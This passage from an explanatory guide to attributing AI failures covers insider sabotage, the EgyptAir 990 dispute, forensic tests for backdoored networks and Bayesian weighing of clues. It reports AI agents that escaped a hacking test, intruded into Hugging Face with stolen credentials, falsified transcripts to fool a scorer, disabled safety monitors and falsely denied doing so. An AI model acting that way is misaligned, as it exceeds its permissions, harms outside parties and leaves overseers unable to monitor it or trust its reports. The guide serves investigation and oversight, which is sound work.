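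No court tested any of these explanations. Members of Congress asked xAI what checks it had actually introduced after May and whether it had followed a different process in July (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The questions were reasonable because a company can protect its reputation by blaming one unnamed employee. Even if records showed who made the May change, investigators would need evidence of that person's purpose before calling it sabotage.

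### EgyptAir 990: agreement on the flight path, but not on the cause

An aviation case shows how much investigators can learn from good recordings. On 31 October 1999, an EgyptAir Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt asked the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate. The times below come from the NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002).

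| Time | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 01:48:19 | The cockpit door operates as the captain leaves for the toilet |
| 01:49:45 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 01:49:53 | The throttles move to idle |
| 01:49:54 | The elevators on the tail move sharply nose-down |
| 01:50:06 | The captain returns, asking what is happening |
| 01:50:21 | The left and right elevators begin to move in opposite directions, and the engine fuel switches start moving to "cutoff" |
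| 01:50:31 | The captain begins repeatedly asking the other pilot to pull with him |

The other pilot was the relief first officer, a member of the flight's second crew. The NTSB concluded that he was alone when the dive began. It compared the recorded elevator movements with four kinds of mechanical failure. In three of them, a failed elevator would have stayed where the failure put it, but both elevators moved back together after the captain returned. One version of the fourth kind matched the recorded movements for only a few seconds. In a simulator, pilots consistently recovered from the failures.

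The NTSB found that the relief first officer's control inputs caused the crash, but it did not determine why he made them. The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident* denies that he deliberately crashed the aircraft and interprets the same evidence differently.

| Evidence | American reading | Egyptian reading |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody disconnected the autopilot by hand | Nothing on the recorders gave a reason to do so | He may have felt an odd movement in the controls, as another captain had a day earlier |
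| He calmly repeated "I rely on God" | A pilot surprised by a dive would show alarm | Egyptians often use the phrase when starting an everyday task |
| The elevators moved in opposite directions | One pilot was pushing while the other pulled | Airflow near the speed of sound may have moved them, or part of the right elevator may have broken off |
| Investigators found sheared rivets and a sheared pin in the elevator system | No failure they examined matches the recorded movements | Parts may have jammed before the dive |

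The Egyptian authority also suggested that he might have been avoiding an unknown object, and complained that the United States had withheld radar data needed to check this. The NTSB found no conflicting traffic.

The evidence that the pilot started the dive is strong, but the recordings contain very little about why. The NTSB calculated that a mechanical failure could match the first elevator movement only if the forces on the elevators were about 79% greater than it had assumed. An elevator fault also can't explain why the throttles moved to idle a second before the elevators moved. Egypt had a fair point about the later part of the dive, because Boeing had no validated data on the elevators above 0.91 times the speed of sound, but the dive began below that speed.

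Neither side persuaded the other. The aviation journalist David Learmount wrote that their interpretations agreed only on the aircraft's path. He also quoted the Egyptian team's conclusion that a double failure in the elevator system was unconfirmed but "plausible". Egypt's search for a mechanical fault was still useful. According to Egypt's response to the NTSB, its warnings about the rivets led American regulators to order inspections of other 767s.

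### Whether somebody built a model to do harm

Sabotage can also be inside a trained model, with no suspicious line of code to find. In *Towards AI forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2023) asked how an investigator could tell whether somebody had built a system to cause an incident. They call a system "malicious by design" if someone trained, designed or changed it to behave maliciously. Their three experiments used image-recognition networks. They assumed the investigator could run the suspect network and read its internal signals from memory, but did not have its source code.

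The first experiment is based on an imagined drone that films football matches by following the referee. A saboteur has also trained it to recognise one player's shirt number, so that it can drop on that player in what looks like an accident. Schneider and Breitinger sorted the signals in the drone's neural network into 500 groups and found the six pictures that most strongly activated a representative signal from each. If all six show a number 10 shirt, the network has probably learned to detect that number. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how consistently such pictures shared the target's number, tampered networks averaged 5.0 in their top layers and clean networks averaged 0.

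The difference was much smaller when the drone's normal job included telling players apart, because both the tampered and the clean networks had learned to read shirt numbers. The tampered networks then averaged 1.3 and the clean ones 0.4. An investigator would need a clean network for comparison and might have to train one.

In the second experiment's scenario, a saboteur wants a parcel drone to drop its load on a particular person instead of a landing pad. Everyday photographs stood in for the pad and the person. When the saboteur replaced the landing-pad examples in the training data, the network got 99% of ordinary landing-pad pictures wrong, compared with 40% for a clean network. When the saboteur kept those examples and added the new target, the network got 42% wrong, so it looked normal on this test. The error rate across all pictures was about 44% in every case, so an ordinary accuracy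 test would have missed both kinds of tampering. The researchers could still separate pictures resembling the hidden target from the rest by comparing internal signals.

The third experiment tested whether an investigator could identify a kind of picture the network had never learned. The method was right in 70% to 100% of tests, depending on the network and the pictures. It was much less reliable at showing whether the investigator's own collection lacked something the network had learned. Accuracy on that task ranged from 13% to 100%, depending partly on a threshold the researchers chose, so an investigator who never thinks to test for number 10 could miss it.

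These were small image networks. Schneider and Breitinger acknowledge that the methods need pictures similar to those from the incident and a person to judge which patterns are suspicious. Even a clear result shows only what a network responds to. A broadcaster might have a good reason to train a drone to recognise number 10, so investigators would still need to know who chose the training data and what task they had given the drone.

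### Fairness to staff under suspicion

A suspected employee can suffer serious harm long before anyone establishes the facts. In its response to the NTSB, Egypt complained that American officials had leaked and discussed a mistranslation of the cockpit recording less than two days after recovering the recorders. Investigators first understood the relief first officer's phrase as "I place my fate in the hands of God" and later corrected it to "I rely on God", but by then a theory of suicide was already public. Egypt also objected that the NTSB had published unverified FBI reports about him.

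Companies can do similar damage while revealing less. Babuschkin did not name the employee behind Grok's February instruction, but he said publicly that the person had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Colleagues could probably have worked out who it was, and the fault lay at least partly with a process that let one person change the instructions alone.

Investigators can also find false suspects by searching too widely, just as checking many attributes of failed machines produces chance matches. A search of 200 engineers' browsing histories could easily find several innocent people who had recently looked up how to delete files quickly. Lu's searches were much better evidence because they matched the code and the deleted data.

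To be fair, investigators should apply the same temporary limits to everyone who could have made the change, and shouldn't publicly call any of them a suspect. They should check whether somebody stole a password before attributing an account's actions to its owner. An employee under suspicion should see the main evidence and have a chance to explain it, since a manager may have requested a command that looks odd. The manager who approved the change shouldn't judge the case, because blaming the employee who made it may be the manager's easiest way to avoid blame.

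### Logs that administrators can't edit

A hash-chained log can reveal that an administrator altered an entry, but investigators also need the original. The operator can immediately send each entry to separate storage that accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions until a fixed date. If different people run the two systems and neither group has passwords for the other's system, one person can't both do the harm and erase the record, though two people working together still could.

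An insider may instead stop the log from being sent, so the storage system should raise an alarm when regular entries stop arriving. Investigators should look into a gap that begins just before a harmful change if the machine kept running, although a network fault can also cause such a gap.

A log also records which account was used, not who used it. If six engineers share one administrator password, even a perfect log can't show which of them acted. Giving each engineer a separate account with a physical security key narrows the list of suspects and can clear those who weren't involved.

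The EgyptAir recorders had a related gap because they stored the positions of the elevators but not of the pilots' control columns, so investigators had to infer who was pushing and who was pulling. In April 2000 the NTSB recommended video recorders in cockpits. An AI operator can similarly record administrators' screens while they use their most powerful commands. An early version of Schneider and Breitinger's *AI Forensics* (2020) suggested that laws requiring AI systems to collect certain information while they run could help investigators.

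The operator can require a second person's approval for commands that affect a whole fleet, such as a general stop order or a new system prompt. A lone saboteur then has to deceive a colleague, who can later tell investigators what reason the saboteur gave for the change. Waiting for approval could be dangerous in an emergency, so one person should still be able to act alone, with an automatic alert sent immediately to several others.

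## Check whether an AI system acted on its own

An AI system can also break into other systems or issue harmful commands without any outsider or employee telling it to cause harm. To conclude that this happened, investigators have to establish that the system took the harmful steps and that no person asked for them. The second part is harder because, if they find no instruction, there may have been none or the record may be lost, and a saboteur has an obvious reason to blame the AI.

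The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For several days nobody knew whose AI had done it.

### An intruder without an owner

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The company had told law enforcement, but it did not know which model the agents ran on. It thought the model might be a commercial one with its restrictions bypassed, or an openly available one with no restrictions.

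Both guesses were wrong. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. The company had been measuring their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, and the models had left their test environment.

OpenAI had been slow to realise this. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents first reached the public internet on 8 July, but the company did not find evidence linking them to Hugging Face until 20 July.

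### What each company could establish

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, dated between 9 and 13 July, according to its timeline as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The actions averaged about 163 an hour for four and a half days. No person types commands at that rate for that long, but an ordinary attack program could send them, so the speed alone didn't show that an AI system was choosing the steps.

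Hugging Face had its own server logs. While stopping the intrusion, it also retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. It used AI to read the logs, which took hours instead of days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open model on its own computers.

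| Question | Hugging Face's records | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and when? | Yes, for the actions it recovered | Yes, from transcripts of the agents' runs |
| Which model ran them? | No | Yes |
| What had a person asked them to do? | No | Yes |
| Why did they choose Hugging Face? | Only by inference | Yes, as far as their written reasoning is reliable |

Rob T. Lee, writing for the security-training organisation SANS, reports that the agents had scattered code from their hacking test across Hugging Face's systems, and that investigators couldn't tell it from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. That was sensible, because mistaking a real rootkit for test code would have left an intruder inside. But an investigator who assumed that every tool was meant for the break-in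 would have misjudged the intruder's aim.

The two companies connected their cases on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials (passwords and access keys) among files the agents had stored in another person's account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

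Each of these clues would have been weak alone. Two unrelated intruders can find the same leaked password. An outside attacker who hijacked an OpenAI server would also have left OpenAI's name in the logs, much as the attackers in Poland probably used a programming school's server. Two unrelated intruders are much less likely to share the credentials, the server and the storage account. Before the match, Hugging Face had a detailed record of an unknown intruder, and OpenAI had misbehaving agents but no known victim outside the company.

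OpenAI's admission is credible partly because it was embarrassing. But the company also had an interest in saying that nobody had wanted the intrusion, so an outside check was important. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provided one. The three researchers, from the AI-testing group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. Roughly 1,200 agents had communicated, although the test was meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of those joined the intrusion.

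This is strong evidence about what the agents did, but it has limits. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, and they say these tools are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI ran its own investigation.

### Whether to call it an attack

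The agents pursued a goal for days without authorised access, but an external attack also has to be deliberate, and no person seems to have wanted this intrusion. To Hugging Face, it looked the same as an attack by a person. Purposeful steps are normally good evidence of a hostile person, but here they showed only that something was pursuing a goal.

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Others thought OpenAI was being treated too leniently. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, said that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers rather than marketing staff would have written his press release (The National, 2026).

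Schneier asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under its main computer-crime law, and compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. The comparison is useful but imperfect. An appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction because he had meant to enter other people's computers, even if he hadn't meant to damage them. No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant its models to enter Hugging Face's computers.

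"Unintended AI action" therefore describes the intrusion better than "attack" does, but it leaves open who was at fault. People have described the event in three other ways, and each leads to a different response.

If the incident was an accident, Hugging Face does not have to expect the same enemy to return, and there is little reason to punish anyone. That fits the evidence about intent. But "accident" also suggests bad luck, and much of what is in the public record was not luck.

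If it was a design flaw, the remedy is to change the test and the training. Some of the test's tasks were impossible because they required agents to break into software through a weakness that couldn't be used that way, which the test's developers hadn't realised. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be unusually persistent. Other developers who use impossible tasks or train for persistence would then have a reason to check their own systems, which they wouldn't have if the cause were one company's carelessness.

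If it was negligence, OpenAI may owe compensation, and regulators have a reason to supervise its tests. This depends on what the company knew beforehand:

- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unexpected network activity. Staff traced it to a run of the hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found.
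- On 7 July hacking tests resumed, and the next day agents reached the internet.

In its defence, OpenAI says the agents got out through a different, previously unknown weakness, and that the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood why the agents' communication mattered. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. The decision to resume two days after finding a compromised server is the strongest evidence of negligence. A court would probably also ask what precautions other developers were taking at the time.

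These descriptions can all be partly true. The impossible tasks help explain why the agents started to cheat, and the decision to resume explains why they could do it again.

### Can investigators believe what the model wrote?

Investigators have to infer a human suspect's aim from conduct and messages. An AI agent often also leaves written reasoning from when it acted, and it will answer questions afterwards, but both the reasoning and the answers can be wrong.

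In the Hugging Face case, the company and OpenAI first said that the agents had been after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues corrected this after reading the written reasoning in the transcripts, concluding that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This affects the repair because hiding the solutions better would not stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

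The agents' reasoning is also evidence of whether they recognised that they were doing something wrong. The transcripts show agents writing that the intrusion was outside their task and unethical, then joining it because it might help the group. This conflicts with Forlini's (2026) suggestion, in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that the models might not have considered the intrusion cheating.

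Investigators can check such reasoning against what the agents did. An engineer at Hugging Face told Forlini that the agents sent every destructive command to its cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. This is good evidence against sabotage, but a careful spy would avoid damage too. The agents' choice of data is better evidence against ordinary spying. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests, although they also copied some of the company's private code.

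The transcripts were not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, which would be roughly 90 out of 1,300. The falsifications were small and meant to fool the scorer rather than people, and the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. Even so, a falsified transcript could mislead an investigator who had nothing to compare it with. The agents couldn't falsify Hugging Face's server logs in the same way, which is another reason to compare the two companies' records.

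Statements a model makes afterwards deserve less trust. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, where its agents had weakened the systems that watch for misbehaviour. On 3 October an agent making a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts.

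The second case was discovered on 6 October. An agent moving a program to a new set-up removed the program's monitor to match an example. The agent then told the user it had not removed the monitor.

An investigator who relied on that answer would have looked for another cause. The program's code was better evidence, because it would show that the monitor was gone whatever the agent said.

The false denial doesn't prove that the agent meant to escape monitoring. The agent might have been hiding what it did, but language models also give wrong accounts of their work when they have nothing to hide. In both incidents, the agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were too obedient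 or tended to evade monitoring.

Investigators could test those two explanations by replaying the job on an isolated copy, with the example changed to include a monitor. If the agent keeps the monitor in nearly every run, it was probably just copying the example. If it still removes the monitor in many runs, copying can't be the whole explanation.

Written reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI's documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the false denial, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) also describes a trade-off in which models behave better but are harder to monitor. With such a model, a transcript that contains no hostile plan is weaker evidence that there was none.

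Deception by agents is common enough that investigators should expect it. METR's list of known cases, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 25 in which an agent both exceeded its task and did something deceptive. In none of the listed cases had an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. The October cases show that agents can now disable monitors effectively.

### What would show that a person gave the order

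To test whether a person was behind an agent's actions, investigators can look at four kinds of record.

| Record | What would point to a person | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accounts | Someone started or redirected the agent outside normal work | A thief may have used the account |
| Prompts | The instructions name the victim or ask for the harm | The order may have come from a web page or another agent |
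| Payment records | Someone paid for the model or servers used only for the harmful run | The card or account may be stolen |
| Agent identifiers | A label links the agent to the person or company running it | The agent may drop the label or use somebody else's |

The prompts are usually the most informative evidence. At OpenAI, a person had asked the models to hack software assigned in the test, not Hugging Face. If the prompt had named Hugging Face, the incident would have counted as an attack by whoever wrote it. A vaguer prompt, such as "get the answers by any means", would fall between these two cases, because its author would have invited harm but left the target open.

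Investigators have to trace an instruction back to its origin. One of OpenAI's agents sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. Among 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that came directly or indirectly from that agent. A transcript might therefore contain a clear order to attack Hugging Face even though no person had given one. A person could also have given the order to the first agent, even if every later transcript showed only messages from other agents.

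Tracing accounts and payments can lead investigators to innocent people. During the intrusion, OpenAI's models used accounts belonging to others on four outside services. An investigator who traced the bills for those accounts would have reached customers whose credentials had leaked.

An agent identifier would work somewhat like a vehicle's number plate. The operator would attach it to everything the agent sends, and a victim could use it to find out who to contact. It would have saved Hugging Face days if it had stayed attached throughout the intrusion. But an agent that logs in with a stolen password appears to its victim as the password's owner, so identifiers would help most with agents that stay within the rules.

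Outsiders can sometimes identify the operator anyway. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and traced the posts to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published. The wiki's records were public, while at Hugging Face almost everything that identified the intruder was in private files.

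### Officials facing a crisis of unknown origin

Identifying the culprit would matter even more if people had died. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025, with different participants each time. In each two-hour session, the participants played senior US national-security officials advising the president.

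The exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. The agents had no known motive.

The participants' preferred response depended heavily on who they thought was responsible:

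- If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that might include China.
- If it was an AI system acting on its own, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks.

The participants judged that they couldn't do all of these at once, because preparing to fight China would make close cooperation with it very difficult. They asked for better ways to find out who owned an AI agent and whether it had caused harm by accident or on purpose. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

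These results show what informed people thought they would need, but they don't predict what a government would do. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the other 33 were analysts. The researchers also designed the scenario around a loss of control over AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes related exercises that RAND has since helped to run in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials.

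Participants in the American exercise had an advantage because they learned for certain in the second turn who was responsible. Hugging Face learned who was responsible for the intrusion into its systems only because OpenAI found the evidence and came forward. Schneier thought the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. American officials might then have had to choose a response while the prompts and transcripts that could show whether anyone had ordered the intrusion were on computers in China.

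## Weigh the explanations and say how sure the finding is

Investigators who have checked all five explanations often end up with clues that conflict. An engineer's change went live just before the failure, which suggests an accident, but somebody also logged in from an unfamiliar machine. Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability theory, shows how to combine them:

odds of an attack after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

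The odds are the probability of an attack divided by the probability that there was none, so a 5% chance is 5/95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the clue is after an attack than after an accident. If an unfamiliar log-in turns up after 40% of attacks and 5% of accidents, its ratio is 8. A clue that is equally common after both has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the odds, even if it looks suspicious.

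In the calculations below, "attack" covers both outsiders and insiders, and "accident" covers everything else, including an AI system acting on its own.

### How often failures turn out to be attacks

The calculation starts from a base rate, the share of similar failures that turned out to be attacks. No such rate exists yet for mass AI failures, so investigators have to borrow one from another field, such as telecoms. Telecoms companies in the EU must report major incidents to national authorities, which send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) sorts these incidents by root cause.

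| Root cause | All incidents, 2012–2024 | All incidents, 2024 | Failures by third parties, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 65% | 60% | 65% |
| Human error | 20% | 19% | 29% |
| Natural phenomena | 10% | 13% | 3% |
| Malicious action | 6% | 8% | 3% |
| Number of incidents | 1,930 | 188 | 65 |

The malicious share was 5.1% in 2016 and 2.5% in 2017, according to Capacity Media's *European telcos reported 169 major security incidents in 2017*, and 10% in 2023, so about 5% is a reasonable starting figure for telecoms. The third-party column may be the closest match to a mass AI failure, since so many AI products depend on an outside supplier, but its 3% comes from only two incidents.

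These figures may not carry over to AI, partly because the attacks were so different. Of the 15 malicious incidents in 2024, seven involved cut cables, three arson and three stolen cable. Over all 13 years, nearly half of the malicious incidents were denial-of-service attacks, and only 2% (about two incidents) exploited a software vulnerability. ENISA has no category for an AI system acting on its own. It also received no reports of cross-border incidents in 2024, whereas a fault at one model supplier could affect customers on several continents.

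The malicious share is probably too low as well, because an attack that the operator mistakes for a fault is counted as a fault. The attack on the Polish heat plant, which the plant blamed on its contractor, would have been miscounted this way if CERT Polska had not looked again.

The choice of dataset can matter more than any of these corrections. A threat report collects hostile activity and leaves out most ordinary breakdowns, so a base rate taken from one will overstate the probability of an attack. For example, ENISA's 2025 threat report covers nearly 4,900 incidents, and 77% of them were denial-of-service attacks, according to CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across Europe*. An investigator who took a base rate from that report would start with a probability of attack of at least 77%. A suitable dataset would have included the failure whether or not anyone had caused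 it deliberately.

### A worked case

Suppose a hospital group's AI scheduling assistants all stop working one afternoon. The investigators start at 5% for attack and find three clues.

| Step | Multiply the odds by | Odds of attack | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | | 0.053 | 5% |
| Somebody changed the settings just before the failure | 1/10 | 0.0053 | 0.5% |
| An unfamiliar administrator log-in | 8 | 0.042 | 4% |
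| A second system fails the same afternoon | 3 | 0.126 | 11% |

Together, the three clues multiply the odds of an attack by 2.4, so they slightly favour that explanation. The probability of an attack is still only 11% because attacks were rare to begin with. This figure depends heavily on the starting probability, and the same clues would give about 6% if we started from 2.5%, or 21% if we started from 10%.

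The ratios also depend on the organisation. A recent change counts 10 to 1 against attack only where changes are infrequent. At a company that makes hundreds of changes a day, the ratio is close to 1 and the probability of attack rises to about 56%.

An unfamiliar log-in is weaker evidence of an attack if an AI agent could have acted on its own, because agents can use stolen passwords too, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. If agents caused 10% of such failures and left an unfamiliar log-in as often as attackers do, that clue's ratio would fall from 8 to about 4.6, and the final result would fall from 11% to 7%.

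The investigators then learn that the second system stopped because its software licence had expired. They therefore remove that clue, and the probability returns to about 4%.

The investigators then learn from the logs that somebody made the settings change through the unfamiliar log-in. The first two clues are now parts of one event, so the investigators can no longer multiply their separate ratios, 1/10 and 8. They have to estimate how often an attack would involve a harmful change through an unfamiliar log-in, and how often an accident would. If the estimates are 20% for an attack and 0.5% for an accident (such as a mistake by an engineer working from a new laptop), the ratio is 40. The odds of an attack become 40/19, or about 2.1, which is a probability of about 68%.

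Nobody can measure a ratio like 40 precisely, so the investigators should try other values. A ratio of 20 gives a 51% probability of an attack, and a ratio of 80 gives 81%. An attack is more likely than not across that range, but an accident remains a serious possibility.

### Double counting, planted clues and early theories

In that case, treating connected clues as separate made an attack look too unlikely, but the same mistake can also make one look too likely. Suppose two security companies each report a suspicious log-in, and the investigators multiply the odds of an attack by 8 twice. That raises a 5% chance of an attack to 77%. If both companies were describing the same log entry, the investigators should have multiplied only once, which gives 30%. For the same reason, the overlapping reports from four Spanish cybersecurity bodies on the 2025 blackout were weaker evidence than four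 independent searches would have been.

A clue is also worth less if somebody could have faked it. Suppose half of a group's attacks contain a distinctive piece of code that would appear by chance in only 1 in 1,000 attacks by anyone else. The code is then 500 times as likely to appear in an attack by the group as in one by someone else. But if 5% of other attackers would copy the code to frame the group, as the makers of Olympic Destroyer did, that ratio falls to about 10, and a more exact match can't raise it above 10.

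*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) mathematically models how states deter attacks when they can't be sure who attacked. In the model, an attacker who can imitate others prefers to imitate those who are more aggressive or easier to identify, because the victim readily believes they are guilty. Investigators should therefore be especially careful with a clue that points to a usual suspect.

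People also fake evidence to hide accidents. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes how officials altered the medical records of early cases and gave victims' families false death reports. They also put the start of the outbreak at 30 March, although genetic studies later dated the accident to 3 or 4 April. Anyone using the false date to search the facility's records would have looked at the wrong days. Officials denied that the victims had inhaled the bacteria, but autopsies later confirmed that they had.

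Investigators can also mislead themselves by settling on a theory early. Baliga and colleagues recount that in 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq, intruders took sensitive data from US military computers through connections in Abu Dhabi. A Defense Department investigation first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Iranian officials made the opposite mistake when Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged centrifuges at a nuclear site for more than a year. They blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by their own staff.

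Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios for each clue, so the order in which a team finds the clues shouldn't change its conclusion. If the team would have been surer of an attack had it found the log-in before the settings change, it is probably judging later clues by how well they fit the first one. To reduce this bias, someone who doesn't know the leading theory can estimate each ratio. The team can also write down, before looking at a new record, what result would change its mind.

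### What "no evidence of an attack" is worth

A search that finds no sign of an attack is stronger evidence against one if it was likely to find such signs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 failures were attacks, and the logs show nothing suspicious after any of the 900 accidents. If the logs would reveal 90% of attacks, they miss 10, so 10 of the 910 failures with clean logs are attacks. Finding nothing then lowers the probability of an attack from 10% to about 1%. If the logs would reveal only 30% of attacks, they miss 70, so 70 of the 970 failures with clean logs are attacks, and the probability falls only to about 7%.

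Public-health workers call the catch rate a test's sensitivity. The textbook chapter *Diagnostics and Screening* lists it as one of four measures for judging a screening test, along with specificity, which here is the share of accidents that raise no alarm in the logs. Specificity matters most when the logs do raise an alarm. If logs that catch 90% of attacks also raise an alarm after 10% of accidents, the 1,000 failures (100 attacks and 900 accidents) produce 90 true alarms and 90 false ones, so an alarm means only a 50% chance of an attack.

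An operator can estimate the sensitivity of its logs by having staff carry out harmless mock attacks. If the logs record 18 out of 20, the best estimate is 90%, though a true rate of 70% would not be very surprising. The rate for real attacks may be lower still, since outsiders may use methods the staff haven't thought of.

Searching a second set of logs helps most if it would catch attacks that the first set misses. Suppose the starting probability of an attack is 10%, and searching either set catches 70% of attacks. If the first search finds nothing, the probability falls to about 3%. If the second also finds nothing, and the two searches miss attacks independently, it falls to about 1%, because both would miss only 9% of attacks. If an intruder who evades one search always evades the other, it stays at about 3%.

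### Listing the explanations in a matrix

Many intelligence analysts use analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that doesn't use probabilities. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, designed it to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite theory. The analyst lists every explanation across the top of a table and every clue down the side, then marks whether each clue is consistent with each explanation. The explanation with the fewest inconsistencies ranks first. The analyst then checks whether the ranking depends on one or two doubtful clues, and lists future observations that would change it.

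Here is a simple version for the hospital group, before the investigators learned about the licence.

| Clue | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| A settings change just before the failure | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| An unfamiliar administrator log-in | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| A second system fails | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Inconsistencies | 2 | 1 |

The matrix ranks attack first, although Bayes' rule gave it only an 11% probability. Most of the difference comes from the base rate, which the matrix leaves out. With even starting odds, the same three clues would make the probability of attack 71%.

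Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested whether the method helps. They gave a half-day of training in it to a randomly chosen half of 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. All 50 then judged which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and the size of each tribe. The largest tribe made up 45% of the population, but by Bayes' rule the man was most likely, at 46%, to belong to a tribe that made up 30%.

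| What the analysts did | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion consistent with their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Training made analysts think harder about which facts were informative, but it also seems to have made them neglect the base rates, and they were no more accurate overall than untrained analysts. Only five of the 25 trained analysts relied on inconsistencies alone, as the method requires. The researchers could not score every untrained analyst on every measure.

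This was one small experiment with analysts who averaged 14 months' experience, so it doesn't show what long practice could achieve. An earlier study of 24 people, which Dhami and colleagues summarise, found that the method reduced bias only in people without analytic experience, partly because the experienced group was less biased to begin with. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that earlier evaluations used numerical evidence that participants could assume was accurate. Logs that an intruder may have edited are harder to judge.

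The matrix is still a good way to make sure nobody forgets one of the five explanations, and to spot clues that fit all of them. But the evidence does not support using its count of inconsistencies to choose an explanation.

### A points system for disease outbreaks

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they try to tell a natural outbreak from a biological attack. Grunow and Finke (2002), in *A procedure for differentiating between the intentional release of biological warfare agents*, proposed giving points to a list of criteria according to their importance. A higher total indicates that a deliberate release is more likely. The criteria fall into three broad groups, each with a rough equivalent in AI.

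| Criteria | Example in an outbreak | Equivalent in an AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Political, military and social situation | A conflict in which somebody might use a biological weapon | A threat against the operator, or a bitter dispute with staff |
| Features of the pathogen | A germ that is unusual for the region | Code or text with no ordinary reason to be there |
| Course of the epidemic and its symptoms | An unusual pattern of cases | An unusual pattern of failed systems |

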